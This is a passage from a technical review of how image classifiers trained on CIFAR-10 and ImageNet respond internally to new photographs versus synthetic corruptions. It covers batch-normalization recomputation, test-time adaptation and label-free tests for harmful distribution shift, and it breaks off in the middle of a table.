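Another approach is to look at individual neurons. Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023), in *Deephys*, compared the responses of a CIFAR-10 network to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-10.2, the second reproduction of the dataset. They used a ResNet18 with an extra layer of 50 neurons just before the classification layer. For each neuron, they averaged the response over the images of each class and calculated two scores:

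- The novelty score is the neuron's highest class average on CIFAR-10 minus its highest class average on the new images. A large value suggests that the new images lack the pattern to which the neuron responds.
- The spurious score is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the rank correlation between the neuron's class averages on the two datasets. It is high if the neuron now responds to different classes.

Both scores were low on CIFAR-10.2. One neuron responded most to dogs in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, and another responded most to planes in both. Yet accuracy was about 10 points lower than on CIFAR-10. Sarkar and colleagues looked at images that the network confused, such as planes and dogs, and found more mislabelled and difficult ones in CIFAR-10.2. They attribute the lower accuracy to these images.

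That may be part of the explanation, but they don't count the mislabelled images, and class averages can hide a lot of change. Suppose a neuron's average response is 5 for dogs and 2 for cats, and a tenth of the new dog images produce a response of 2. The average for dogs falls to 4.7, so the novelty score is only 0.3. The order of the classes stays the same, so the spurious score is zero. But if the network misclassifies all of those images, it loses 10 points of accuracy on dogs. Accuracy can therefore fall considerably when the averages change only slightly, even if every label is correct.

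Hard or mislabelled images are probably only part of the reason networks trained on CIFAR-10 lose accuracy on reproductions of it. Such images should also have hurt Miller and colleagues' ImageNet networks, but those lost less accuracy on the reproductions.

The change is larger in the connections between neurons. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) study how much each neuron contributes to the neurons in the next layer. Neuron j contributes wᵢⱼaⱼ to neuron i, where aⱼ is neuron j's activation and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. They count a connection as significant for an image if this contribution is large relative to the total that neuron i receives.

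They then compare how often two classes use each connection. If a connection is significant for a share p of the images in one class and a share q in another, the difference between the classes on that connection is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if p = q. With natural logarithms, a connection that is significant for 90 percent of cats and 10 percent of dogs scores about 1.76, while one that is significant for 50 percent of cats and 40 percent of dogs scores about 0.02. A high average over pairs of classes therefore means that different classes use clearly different connections.

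Khaitan and Banerjee calculated this average for a small version of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table includes an untrained copy and a copy trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training images.

| Network | Test images | Separation, last layer | Separation, second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 0.282 | 0.123 |
| ordinary | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.193 | 0.087 |
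| ordinary | TinyImageNet | 0.116 | 0.061 |
| shuffled labels | CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| untrained | CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 0.021 |

The ordinary network's separation in the last layer falls by 32 percent on CIFAR-10.1. This is a substantial fall for what Recht and colleagues call a "minute" shift, although Khaitan and Banerjee describe the results on the two datasets as extremely similar. The smaller size of CIFAR-10.1 is unlikely to explain the fall, since the untrained network scores 0.0121 on both sets.

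TinyImageNet consists of small ImageNet pictures, so it is the closest match to STL-10 among these test sets. On TinyImageNet, the separation falls by 59 percent. But Khaitan and Banerjee could match only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and some of the matches are loose. They list red pandas under cats, and tractors and bullet trains under trucks. Some of the fall may therefore come from differences in what the pictures show, a problem that STL-10's shared classes mostly avoid.

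A search of arXiv found no study that measures how a CIFAR-10 network's features, neurons or connections respond to STL-10. The results on CIFAR-10.1 and TinyImageNet suggest that the classes would be less distinct on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10, but don't show by how much. Khaitan and Banerjee tested no corruptions, so their results don't show whether noise would reduce the separation more than new photographs do.

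### New photographs and corruptions in the same network

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of shift uses ImageNet. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a vision transformer's average features move between ImageNet's validation images and several shifted sets. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original process, GenImage contains AI-generated pictures of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-C is the ImageNet version of CIFAR-10-C. The table gives the cosine distances.

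| Shifted set | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| GenImage | 0.014 | 0.074 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.037 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 0.071 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 0.067 | 0.255 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 0.074 | 0.383 |

Even the mildest corruptions move the average features about 17 times as far as ImageNet-V2 does in the middle layer, and about 14 times as far in the last layer. This is the best support so far for the original claim, read as a claim about features. Unlike corruptions, new photographs leave the average input to the final layer close to what it was.

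The effect of severity on the distance depends on the layer, though. In the middle layer, the distance barely changes with severity, and is slightly greater at severity 1 than at severities 2 to 4. In the last layer, it rises steadily and is nearly 80 percent greater at severity 5 than at severity 1. Gabetni and colleagues suggest that middle layers preserve more information about how the input looks, while the last layers mainly represent its class. If so, the distance in the middle layer shows that an image is corrupted, while the distance in the last layer better indicates how much the corruption interferes with recognising the object. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the features of corrupted images and found that the most useful layer can also change with the dataset.

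In the middle layer, ImageNet-R is closer to ImageNet than any corruption is, but in the last layer it is further away than corruptions of severities 1 to 4. A painting of a penguin may have fairly ordinary low-level statistics and still look unlike the penguins in the training photographs. Part of the distance in the last layer could also arise because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An average over fewer classes would differ even if all the pictures were ordinary photographs.

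Khaitan and Banerjee also found that the separation between classes fell on ImageNet-R, by 83 percent in InceptionV3, 66 percent in ResNet-50 and 72 percent in a vision transformer. In InceptionV3, more connections became significant for each class. They link this increase to mismatched batch normalization (the rescaling of activations), which the next section covers.

A distance between averages captures only movement that many images share. Suppose a shift moves the features of each of 10,000 images by a distance of 1. The average also moves by 1 if they all move in the same direction, but by only about 0.01 if their directions are random and independent. A corruption applies the same kind of operation to every picture, so it is likely to move the features of many of them in a similar direction. New photographs differ from the old ones in many unrelated ways, which can cancel out in the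 average. The small distance for ImageNet-V2 therefore doesn't prove that the features of each new photograph are typical.

### When internal change and accuracy loss go together

Within a single network and a single family of shifts, per-class purity and accuracy can be strongly linked. In Athreya and Rosen's experiment, their correlation is 0.96 across the clean images and all twelve corrupted sets. Even so, accuracy can differ between sets with nearly equal purity. Per-class purity is 0.52 under the strongest motion blur and 0.53 under the strongest fog, but accuracy is 81.8 percent under the blur and 75.8 percent under the fog.

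The link is looser in general because a change in the features matters only if it changes which class gets the highest score. If a shift lowers the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by 0.5, an image with a lead of 3 is still classified correctly, but one with a lead of 0.2 is not. A small change in the features can therefore cause many errors if many images are close to the boundary between two classes.

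Features can also change without any loss of accuracy. Athreya and Rosen compressed ResNet-50 by storing some of its weights as 8-bit integers. Its accuracy stayed at 89.5 percent, but its features clustered less well by class. They changed the network, not the images, but a mild shift in the data could have the same effect.

Noise can also be easier to detect in a network's activations than in its output. *MAGDiff* (2023) used statistical tests to detect Gaussian noise in samples of 100 CIFAR-10 images. At a medium noise level, a test on the activations detected the noise 81 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a test on the network's output probabilities. Many of the internal changes evidently had little effect on the output.

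The opposite case, where the activations look familiar but the predictions are wrong, is easiest to see in an artificial example. Sarkar and colleagues gave each digit in MNIST its own colour, trained a network on the coloured digits and then swapped the colours between digits. Many neurons had learned to respond to colour, so they still responded strongly, but to the wrong digits. The novelty score was low and the spurious score was high. For instance, the network classified an orange 0 as a 2 because it had learned to associate orange with 2s.

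Something similar could happen on STL-10 if a network relies on backgrounds. A bird photographed against open sky might activate neurons that usually respond to airplanes, while every activation stays in its normal range.

Outside image classification, Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, found a link between failure and the similarity of a network's own layers. They used networks that estimate two properties of the universe from simulated maps, and tested them on maps from a different simulation. To compare two layers, they calculated how similar each pair of maps is according to each layer and then measured how well the two sets of similarities agree. If K′ and L′ are the two tables of similarities after centring, the score is

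(K′·L′) / √((K′·K′)(L′·L′)),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

With maps of gas temperature, the networks failed on the new simulation, where their R² fell from 0.99 to 0.16 for one property and from 0.98 to −10.61 for the other. A negative R² is worse than always guessing the average. The layers also became much more alike, as if the later ones were adding little to the earlier ones. With maps of total matter, R² stayed at 0.99 and 0.98, and the layers remained about as different from one another. This is only one failure and one success, but the layer-similarity score ignores the length of the features, so the shrinking that Kang and colleagues describe can't produce the pattern by itself.

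The choice of measure also affects whether internal change appears to match performance. Khaitan and Banerjee compared ImageNet networks using an ordinary distance between activations. The average distance between classes was 29.6 for an InceptionV3 that had memorised random labels and 15.7 for one that had learned the real labels. By that measure, the network that had learned nothing useful about the classes separated them better. Their connection-based measure ranks the two networks correctly, but it can also mislead. It places SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that share no classes with CIFAR-10, only slightly further from CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10.1 is.

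## Does correcting the internal change restore accuracy?

Correcting a few of a network's internal statistics recovers roughly half of the accuracy that a CIFAR-10 classifier loses on CIFAR-10-C. The same correction slightly lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. Researchers have raised accuracy on STL-10 by up to 4.7 points, but only by retraining the network with STL-10 images. Much of the loss from corruptions therefore seems to come from an internal change that is easy to undo, while most of the loss from new photographs seems to have some other cause.

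The measurements in the previous section show only that internal changes and lost accuracy often occur together, while repairs of this kind can test whether the changes cause the loss. If undoing an internal change brings accuracy back, the change was part of the cause. A failed repair is harder to interpret, because either the change did no harm or the repair did not undo it.

### How stored statistics become wrong

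Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep activations on a standard scale. Each layer works on one channel at a time, meaning the activations that one filter produces across an image. It replaces an activation x with

γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. At test time the network normally uses stored values estimated from the training images, so that its prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others.

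Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and noise raises these to 3 and 2. Normalizing with the stored values then gives activations (before γ and β) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, instead of 0 and 1. The next layer's weights were fitted to activations normalized to 0 and 1, so the error carries through to its outputs. Recomputing μ and σ² from a batch of noisy images restores the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 without using labels or changing any weights.

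Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, observed this mismatch in a ResNet-20. On CIFAR-10-C the activations moved outside their training range, and recomputing the batch normalization statistics brought them back. Recomputing the statistics in only the last batch normalization layer made predictions worse than keeping all the stored values, which suggests that the mismatch builds up through the network and that a late correction can't undo it.

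### Recomputing the statistics on corrupted images

Guha Majumdar and Saha's *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) gives the most detailed results for CIFAR-10-C. They recomputed the statistics of an ordinary WideResNet-28x10 from batches of 200 corrupted images, for all fifteen main corruptions at all five severities. They also tested TENT, which recomputes the statistics and then adjusts γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

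| Severity | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics | Gain in points | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 3.5 | 90.87 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 7.0 | 89.12 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 11.6 | 87.55 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 15.7 | 84.79 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 23.1 | 81.42 |

Other networks of this design score about 96 percent on clean images. If this one does too, it loses about 22.5 points on the average corruption, and recomputing the means and variances recovers 12.2 of them, or a little over half. TENT adds only 1.1 points, so nearly all of TENT's benefit comes from the recomputation.

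The gain averages 26 points for noise and 14 for blur, but only 7 for the digital corruptions and 5 for weather. Weather and digital corruptions had reduced accuracy less, so there was less to recover. Adaptation lowered accuracy for six or seven of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, depending on the method. These were all mild cases, such as brightness at severities 1 to 3 and the lightest fog, where the unadapted network already scored 90 percent or more. The stored statistics were presumably still about right for those images, and an estimate from 200 pictures is less precise than one from the whole training set.

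The repair also works on ImageNet-C, though less completely. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2 to 50.7 percent. The network scores about 76 percent on clean images, so this is a little under a third of the loss. They obtained 48.6 percent with only eight images at a time, by blending the new statistics with the stored ones:

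μ = (N μ_stored + n μ_new) / (N + n),

where n is the number of new images and N sets how much weight the stored mean keeps. They used the same formula for the variance.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that changes in means and variances explain most of the accuracy loss on corrupted images, but over two thirds of their ResNet-50's loss remains after the correction. The claim fits CIFAR-10-C better. Their narrower argument is more convincing. If accuracy rises when only the scale of the activations changes, the features that the network relies on must still be present in the corrupted images. The remaining loss may come partly from detail that the corruption destroyed and partly from changes that means and variances don't capture, such as how features vary together. Nado and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics brought this joint variation closer to its original form without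 fully restoring it.

Two checks strengthen the causal reading. Nado and colleagues computed the statistics from the first batch of each corrupted set, reused them for all the others, and kept nearly all of the benefit, so little of the benefit depends on the network seeing the very images it is about to classify. The second check addresses the possibility that batch normalization itself might be the weakness. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with two alternatives to it, and these did slightly better on ImageNet-C than the batch-normalized network with stored statistics but clearly worse than the one with recomputed statistics. Corruption evidently disrupts the activations of those networks as well, and they have no stored means and variances to update.

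### The same repair on new photographs

*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2024) applies eight methods to both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10.1. Five adapt the layers that compute the features, and the other three adapt only the final layer or the predictions. The CIFAR-10-C figures are averages over fifteen corruptions and five severities.

| Method | What it adapts | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
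|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 73.46 | 88.25 |
| recomputed statistics | features | 85.41 | 86.45 |
| TENT | features | 87.57 | 86.75 |
| CoTTA | features | 88.23 | 86.75 |
| SHOT | features | 86.69 | 86.50 |
| SAR | features | 85.46 | 86.45 |
| LAME | predictions | 73.48 | 88.20 |
| T3A | final layer | 74.94 | 88.28 |
| STAD | final layer | 76.99 | 88.42 |

All five methods that adapt the features gain at least 12 points on CIFAR-10-C and lose at least 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.1. Only T3A and STAD (the team's own method) beat the unadapted model on CIFAR-10.1, by 0.03 and 0.17 points. CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 test images, so even the larger gain means only three or four more images classified correctly.

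The unadapted accuracies on CIFAR-10-C match those of Guha Majumdar and Saha almost exactly at every severity, so both teams probably used the same trained network. Their agreement on CIFAR-10-C is a check on the calculation rather than evidence from a second model. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) independently supports the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, reporting that recomputing the statistics raised a network's error there from 12.1 to 14.1 percent.

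Results on ImageNet are similar. Recomputing the statistics lowered the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.0 to 58.3 percent on ImageNet-V2, the reproduction of ImageNet's test set. They say this is to be expected, because the stored statistics still describe the new photographs accurately. Schneider and colleagues also found no gain on ImageNet-V2. As the batches grew, accuracy approached that of the unadapted network, as it should if the true means and variances have barely changed and small batches only add error. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) likewise finds that recomputed statistics work less well on natural shifts than on corruptions.

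New photographs may change the activations of each image even if recomputing the statistics doesn't restore accuracy. Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, so that each batch contained a mixture. Every picture was as damaged as before, but recomputing the statistics now reduced the error by only 0.2 points. Recomputing works best when a whole batch shares the same change, and new photographs may not share one. However, Nado and colleagues still saw some benefit on CIFAR-10-C with up to 19 corruptions mixed together.

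Recomputing the statistics can also remove differences that the network uses to classify images, so it undoes damage only when the damage is the main reason the statistics have moved. When Schirmer and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10.1 by class, so that a batch contained mostly one kind of object, accuracy with recomputed statistics fell to 23.8 percent. A batch of frogs has different average activations from a balanced batch, and forcing both to the same mean erases part of what identifies a frog.

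### Which layers need to change

If a corruption mainly disrupts the first steps of processing, adjusting the early layers should be enough to repair the network. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, using a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10. They adjusted one block of layers on a small set of labelled corrupted images, such as 1,000, and kept the rest of the network fixed. Adjusting the first block alone gave almost 3 percent better accuracy on unseen corrupted images than adjusting the whole network.

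A two-layer network of the kind that Lee and colleagues analyse shows why this can happen. Suppose the network computes

f(x) = v·φ(Bx),

where B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the last layer's, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. Now suppose a corruption replaces every image x with Ax, where A is a matrix that has an inverse. Changing B to BA⁻¹ restores the original output exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. In general, no change to v can do the same. If the images stayed the same and someone reversed the labels, the last layer would be the one to change.

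Real corruptions only partly fit this example, because a strong blur is nearly impossible to invert and random noise is different for every picture. The experiment also shows where a repair is easiest to learn from few examples, but damage may occur elsewhere too. The advantage of adjusting the first block shrank as the team supplied more labelled images.

Early layers also matter when no labels are available. Lee and colleagues used a method that makes a network's predictions more confident and more consistent across altered copies of each image. Accuracy over ten corruptions rose from 67.8 to 75.5 percent when the method adjusted only the first two layers, and to 69.7 percent when it adjusted all of them. Adjusting only the last layer left accuracy at 67.8 percent. This agrees with Schirmer and colleagues' results, where the methods that did not change the features gained at most 3.5 points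 on CIFAR-10-C.

When the classes stayed the same but contained different subtypes, such as different vegetables under the label "vegetables", adjusting a middle block worked best. STL-10 seems closer to this case than to a corruption, since its airplanes and dogs are a different mixture from CIFAR-10's. Lee and colleagues did not test STL-10, and their results on other data from new sources varied. For tissue images from a new hospital, adjusting a transformer's first layer raised accuracy from 86.2 to 95.6 percent, perhaps because lighting differs between hospitals. For satellite images from new regions, adjusting the first layer raised accuracy only from 35.5 to 36.0 percent, while adjusting the last three raised it to 44.9. STL-10 could involve both kinds of change, because its photographs come from another source and researchers also shrink them.

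Another approach leaves the network unchanged and classifies images from an earlier layer's output. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh trained only a new final layer attached to an earlier layer. They trained these classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on nineteen corruptions. The classifier on the best intermediate layer beat one retrained on the network's final features by 2 to 5 points on average, depending on the network.

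This gain is modest, and it relied on some corrupted data, because Uselis and Oh used half of the corrupted test images to choose the best layer. But it suggests that some useful information survives in the middle of the network and is lost before the end. When the classifiers were trained on labelled corrupted images, the best intermediate layer's advantage was 6.3 points in a ResNet and only 1.3 in a vision transformer.

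In one set of experiments, repairing the earliest layers worked best, and in the other, the later layers were less reliable. Both results make sense if a corruption disturbs the first layers and the disturbance grows as it passes through the network. Adjusting the first layers would then stop the disturbance near its source, while a classifier on a middle layer would avoid some of the growth.

### Aligning the final features

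A repair can also act on the features themselves, just before classification. Khan, Syed and Bukhari (2026), in *Technical Note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry*, use the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the predicted probabilities respond when the features move in each direction. They estimate this matrix on clean images (F_clean) and on corrupted ones (F_test), and multiply each corrupted image's features by

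A = (F_test + εI)^(−1/2) (F_clean + εI)^(1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. The aim is to make the responses on corrupted images resemble those on clean ones without retraining anything.

The experiment tested three networks on seven CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severities 2 and 3. The ResNet-50 was trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. DINOv3 is a vision transformer trained on images without labels, and CLIP was trained to match 400 million images with text. Accuracies are in percent.

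| Network | No correction | Fisher alignment | Equalised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.50 | 74.08 | 49.54 |
| DINOv3 | 84.89 | 84.97 | 33.76 |
| CLIP | 78.72 | 82.03 | 36.39 |

The ResNet-50 scores about 94 percent on clean images, so its gain of 5.6 points is about a fifth of the accuracy it lost. Under Gaussian noise, the gain peaked at 4.3 points at severity 3 and fell to 1.2 at severity 5. The team suggests that strong noise destroys information that realigning the features cannot restore.

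These gains are uncertain. In a second comparison, run with an earlier version of the ResNet-50, the same method gained only 0.72 points on ResNet-50, 0.14 on DINOv3 and 0.27 on CLIP. DINOv3's accuracy without correction also differed by 17 points between the two comparisons, which a change to the ResNet-50 can't explain. Khan and colleagues warn against assuming that the two sets of results have the same starting point.

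Rescaling the features so that they vary equally in all directions, a standard way of making statistics match, lowered accuracy by 19 to 51 points (last column of the table). A correction can make the features look more regular and still destroy the differences that separate the classes, so a failed repair doesn't show that the corruption left the features intact.

### Adapting a CIFAR-10 network to STL-10

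For STL-10, Dai and colleagues compared six methods that train on labelled CIFAR-10 images and unlabelled STL-10 images together. This training can change the whole network, so it is a much larger intervention than recomputing means and variances. On the nine shared classes, the unadapted network scored 77.0 percent and the six methods scored 77.3, 78.1, 78.3, 80.1, 80.3 and 81.7 percent. The best method removed about a fifth of the errors. By comparison, recomputing the means and variances removes 37 percent of the errors at severity 2 of CIFAR-10-C and 53 percent at severity 5.

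Even the 4.7-point gain may be partly due to low accuracy before adaptation. Cicek and Soatto's unadapted network scored 79.4 percent on the same nine classes, and Maddox and colleagues' unadapted WideResNet-28x10 probably scored between 82 and 85. A better network can apparently raise STL-10 accuracy as much as adaptation can.

All the networks in this comparison, including the unadapted one, also normalized each input image separately, which makes a network insensitive to uniform changes in the brightness or contrast of a colour channel. If STL-10 differed from CIFAR-10 mainly in these ways, the unadapted network should already have been accurate on STL-10. Its accuracy of 77.0 percent suggests that other differences between the datasets cause most of the difficulty.

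Adaptation from STL-10 to CIFAR-10 suggests that separating the classes helps more than aligning the overall distributions of features. Dai and colleagues added two components to a method that scored 69.2 percent. One pulls the two datasets' overall feature distributions together, and by itself it gained 1.0 point. The other pulls images of the same predicted class together and pushes different classes apart, and by itself it gained 4.2 points. With both, accuracy was 75.2 percent. This fits the earlier evidence that new photographs hardly change a network's average features but make the classes less distinct.

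### Does a new dataset simply leave less to repair?

Correcting the internal change may improve accuracy on new photographs only slightly, even when those photographs affect the network strongly. The correction can't recover much accuracy if little was lost, if the remaining errors come from images that are hard for any model, or if there are too few new images to learn from.

The size of the accuracy loss doesn't explain the difference in how much is recovered. The average corruption at severity 1 lowers the accuracy of Guha Majumdar and Saha's WideResNet-28x10 by about 9 points, and recomputing the statistics recovers 3.5 of them. An ordinary classifier loses a similar amount on CIFAR-10.1, about 8 points, but recomputing the statistics there lowers accuracy further. Corruptions at severity 2 lower accuracy by about 15 points, slightly more than the loss on STL-10's shared classes. Recomputing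 the statistics recovers 7 of those points without retraining, while the methods that retrain on STL-10 recover at most 4.7.

Hard images explain the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 better than the drop on STL-10. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* describes CIFAR-10.1 as containing some hard samples, and harder images account for part of the drop there. For STL-10, Cicek and Soatto's results suggest that unfamiliarity matters much more than difficulty. But accuracy can be just as hard to restore on unfamiliar images as on difficult ones, because rescaling a network's activations can't teach it what a certain kind of airplane looks like if it never learned that in training.

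Other methods can fix some of these errors on CIFAR-10.1. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) was the first to improve an existing model on it, by training the network on the test images with a second task that needs no labels. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* lowered the error from 12.1 to 10.6 percent with several passes over the test set. In both cases the network learned from the new images instead of only correcting its scale. *TTTFlow* (2022) also suggests that the shift has more to do with what the pictures show, because a network's final features look very similar for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 when plotted in two dimensions. Such plots are a rough guide, since a few hundred misplaced images would be easy to overlook.

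A shortage of data can't explain why recomputed statistics fail on CIFAR-10.1, which has 2,000 images. Nado and colleagues found that 100 were enough for most of the benefit on CIFAR-10-C. A shortage could still limit the methods that retrain the network. Adapting from STL-10 to CIFAR-10 gained up to 12.6 points, compared with 4.7 in the other direction, and CIFAR-10's training set is ten times the size of STL-10's. But the network trained on STL-10 started at only 62.6 percent, so it also had more room to improve. Researchers could separate these explanations by adapting the STL-10 network with only 4,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. If the gain fell to about 5 points, scarce data would be a likely reason for the small gains on STL-10 as well.

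## Can a harmful shift be told from a harmless one without labels?

Tests without labels can only partly distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Unlabelled images can show that the data have changed, but the number of errors a classifier makes on them also depends on their correct labels. The most promising tests look for disagreement among models that agree on the training data. One such test usually detects the shift to CIFAR-10.1 with 50 images, but a similar test also flags some datasets where accuracy hardly falls or even rises. Researchers did not try these methods on STL-10, so any comparison of STL-10 with CIFAR-10-C is partly a guess.

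### A large change that does no harm

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, a and b. In the source data, on which the classifier trained, both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 if a is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The classifier ignores b and puts its boundary at a = 0.45, so it is wrong when a lies between 0.45 and 0.5, and its accuracy is 95 percent.

Here are two ways the data could change:

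- Every b increases by 2. A detector that checks whether b is above 1.5 can tell old inputs from new ones perfectly, but the classifier's accuracy is still 95 percent.
- The share of inputs with a between 0.45 and 0.5 rises from 5 to 20 percent, and nothing else changes. Accuracy falls to 80 percent. Given one input that is equally likely to be old or new, even the best possible detector is right only 57.5 percent of the time.

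Both changes are covariate shifts, since the rule for the correct label stays the same. If M is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, then for any such shift

accuracy drop = P_new(M) − P_old(M).

A detector can respond to any difference between the two distributions, but accuracy changes only if the total probability of misclassified inputs changes. Identifying those inputs requires correct labels, so a label-free test needs a substitute for the labels.

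### Raising alarms about harm

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) argues that a warning system should ignore benign shifts, which don't make a model substantially worse. Unnecessary alarms cause delays and make the model more expensive to use.

One of their examples has two classes centred on −2 and 2 along one axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. The share of the second class falls from 70 to 30 percent. A classifier that splits the axis at zero classifies 97.7 percent of each class correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change with the class shares. A test for any change in the data would still detect the shift given enough examples.

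Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether

R_T > R_S + ε,

where R_S is the error rate on the source data, R_T is the error rate on the new data and ε is a tolerance set in advance. They calculate an upper confidence limit for R_S and a lower one for R_T, which they update as new labels arrive. The alarm goes off when the lower limit for R_T exceeds the upper limit for R_S by more than ε. The limits allow for continuous checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level.

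With a tolerance of 5 points and enough labels, this test should raise an alarm for a typical network on STL-10, where such a network loses at least 11 points. It should not raise one under CIFAR-10-C's brightness corruption, where Yin and colleagues' ordinary network lost 1.3 points. The test isn't label-free, because it needs some correct labels, even if they arrive late. But it shows what a label-free method should achieve.

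### Using disagreement in place of labels

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, define a harmful covariate shift as a change in distribution that may weaken a model's generalization. They look for one by training other models to disagree with the original on the new data. If a model can fit CIFAR-10 just as well but classify the new images differently, the training data don't determine how to classify those images, and the original model's predictions on them are less trustworthy.

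Their test, the Detectron, has six steps:

1. Take a trained classifier f and n unlabelled new images.
2. Train a second classifier to give the correct labels on the source training images and to contradict f on the new ones.
3. Remove the new images on which it contradicts f, and train another classifier to contradict f on the rest. Continue for up to five classifiers.
4. Calculate the share of the n images on which at least one classifier contradicted f.
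5. Repeat the procedure 100 times with n unseen source images in place of the new ones.
6. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new images is higher than 95 percent of the rates on source images.

For each new image x, the training in step 2 tries to minimise

−(1 / (C − 1)) × the sum of log p_c(x) over every class c except f's answer,

where C is the number of classes and p_c(x) is the probability that the second classifier gives to class c. With ten classes, this is lowest when f's answer gets a probability of zero and the other nine get one ninth each. Each new image has a weight of only 1/(n + 1). Contradicting f on all of 50 new images is therefore worth slightly less than one correct answer on a source image, which discourages the classifier from sacrificing accuracy on CIFAR-10.

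Ginsberg and colleagues also tried a version that measures how spread out the classifiers' averaged probabilities are (their entropy). The table shows the percentage of 100 trials in which each test detected CIFAR-10.1, with the false alarm rate set at 5 percent.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 | 54 | 83 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 | 56 | 92 |
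| ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 | 52 | 68 |
| comparison of the classifier's output probabilities | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The last two tests check for any difference between the datasets. With so few images, they detect the shift only slightly more often than they raise false alarms. Classifiers are clearly less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, so a general test for change can miss a harmful shift as well as flag a harmless one.

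The disagreements also give some indication of which images f misclassified. As Ginsberg and colleagues added classifiers, f's accuracy rose on the images where none had yet disagreed with it, so f was more likely to be wrong on the images where one disagreed early.

These experiments don't show that the Detectron stays silent on harmless shifts. The other two datasets were tissue images from different hospitals and heart-disease records from different countries' health systems, and accuracy fell significantly on all three. The supporting theorem is also about change and not harm. If the old and new distributions are the same, a classifier is equally likely to contradict f on an unseen image from either. The probability that it contradicts f more often on n new images than on n old ones is then at most

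½ × (1 − (2n choose n) / 4ⁿ),

or about 0.41 for n = 10. A higher probability proves that the distributions differ, but the difference could be harmless.

The test could go wrong in the example with a and b. A flexible second classifier could copy f whenever b is below 1 and contradict it whenever b is above 2. It would then agree with f on all the source data and disagree on all the new data, even though f is equally accurate on both. The Detectron works only if training doesn't easily find such rules. Ginsberg and colleagues found that classifiers trained for too long learn to contradict f on nearly all the images, whether from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-10.1.

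### Alarms on datasets where accuracy holds up

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on both harmless and harmful shifts. They used TabPFN and TabICL, two models for tabular data that take a labelled training set as part of their input and need no further training. Half of the 14 datasets are ordinary tables, and the other half are images or texts that pretrained networks converted into features. One of the image datasets is CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted set.

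Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than 4.8 points, a threshold they base on sampling error. By this standard, seven of the shifts are harmful and seven are benign. The table shows the percentage of 128-example batches on which some of the detectors raised an alarm. CALD is the team's own method.

| Detector | Adult Income (accuracy up 9.4 points) | Diabetes Readmission (up 2.3) | Credit Default (down 2.8) | CIFAR-10.1 (down 12.4) |
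|---|---|---|---|---|
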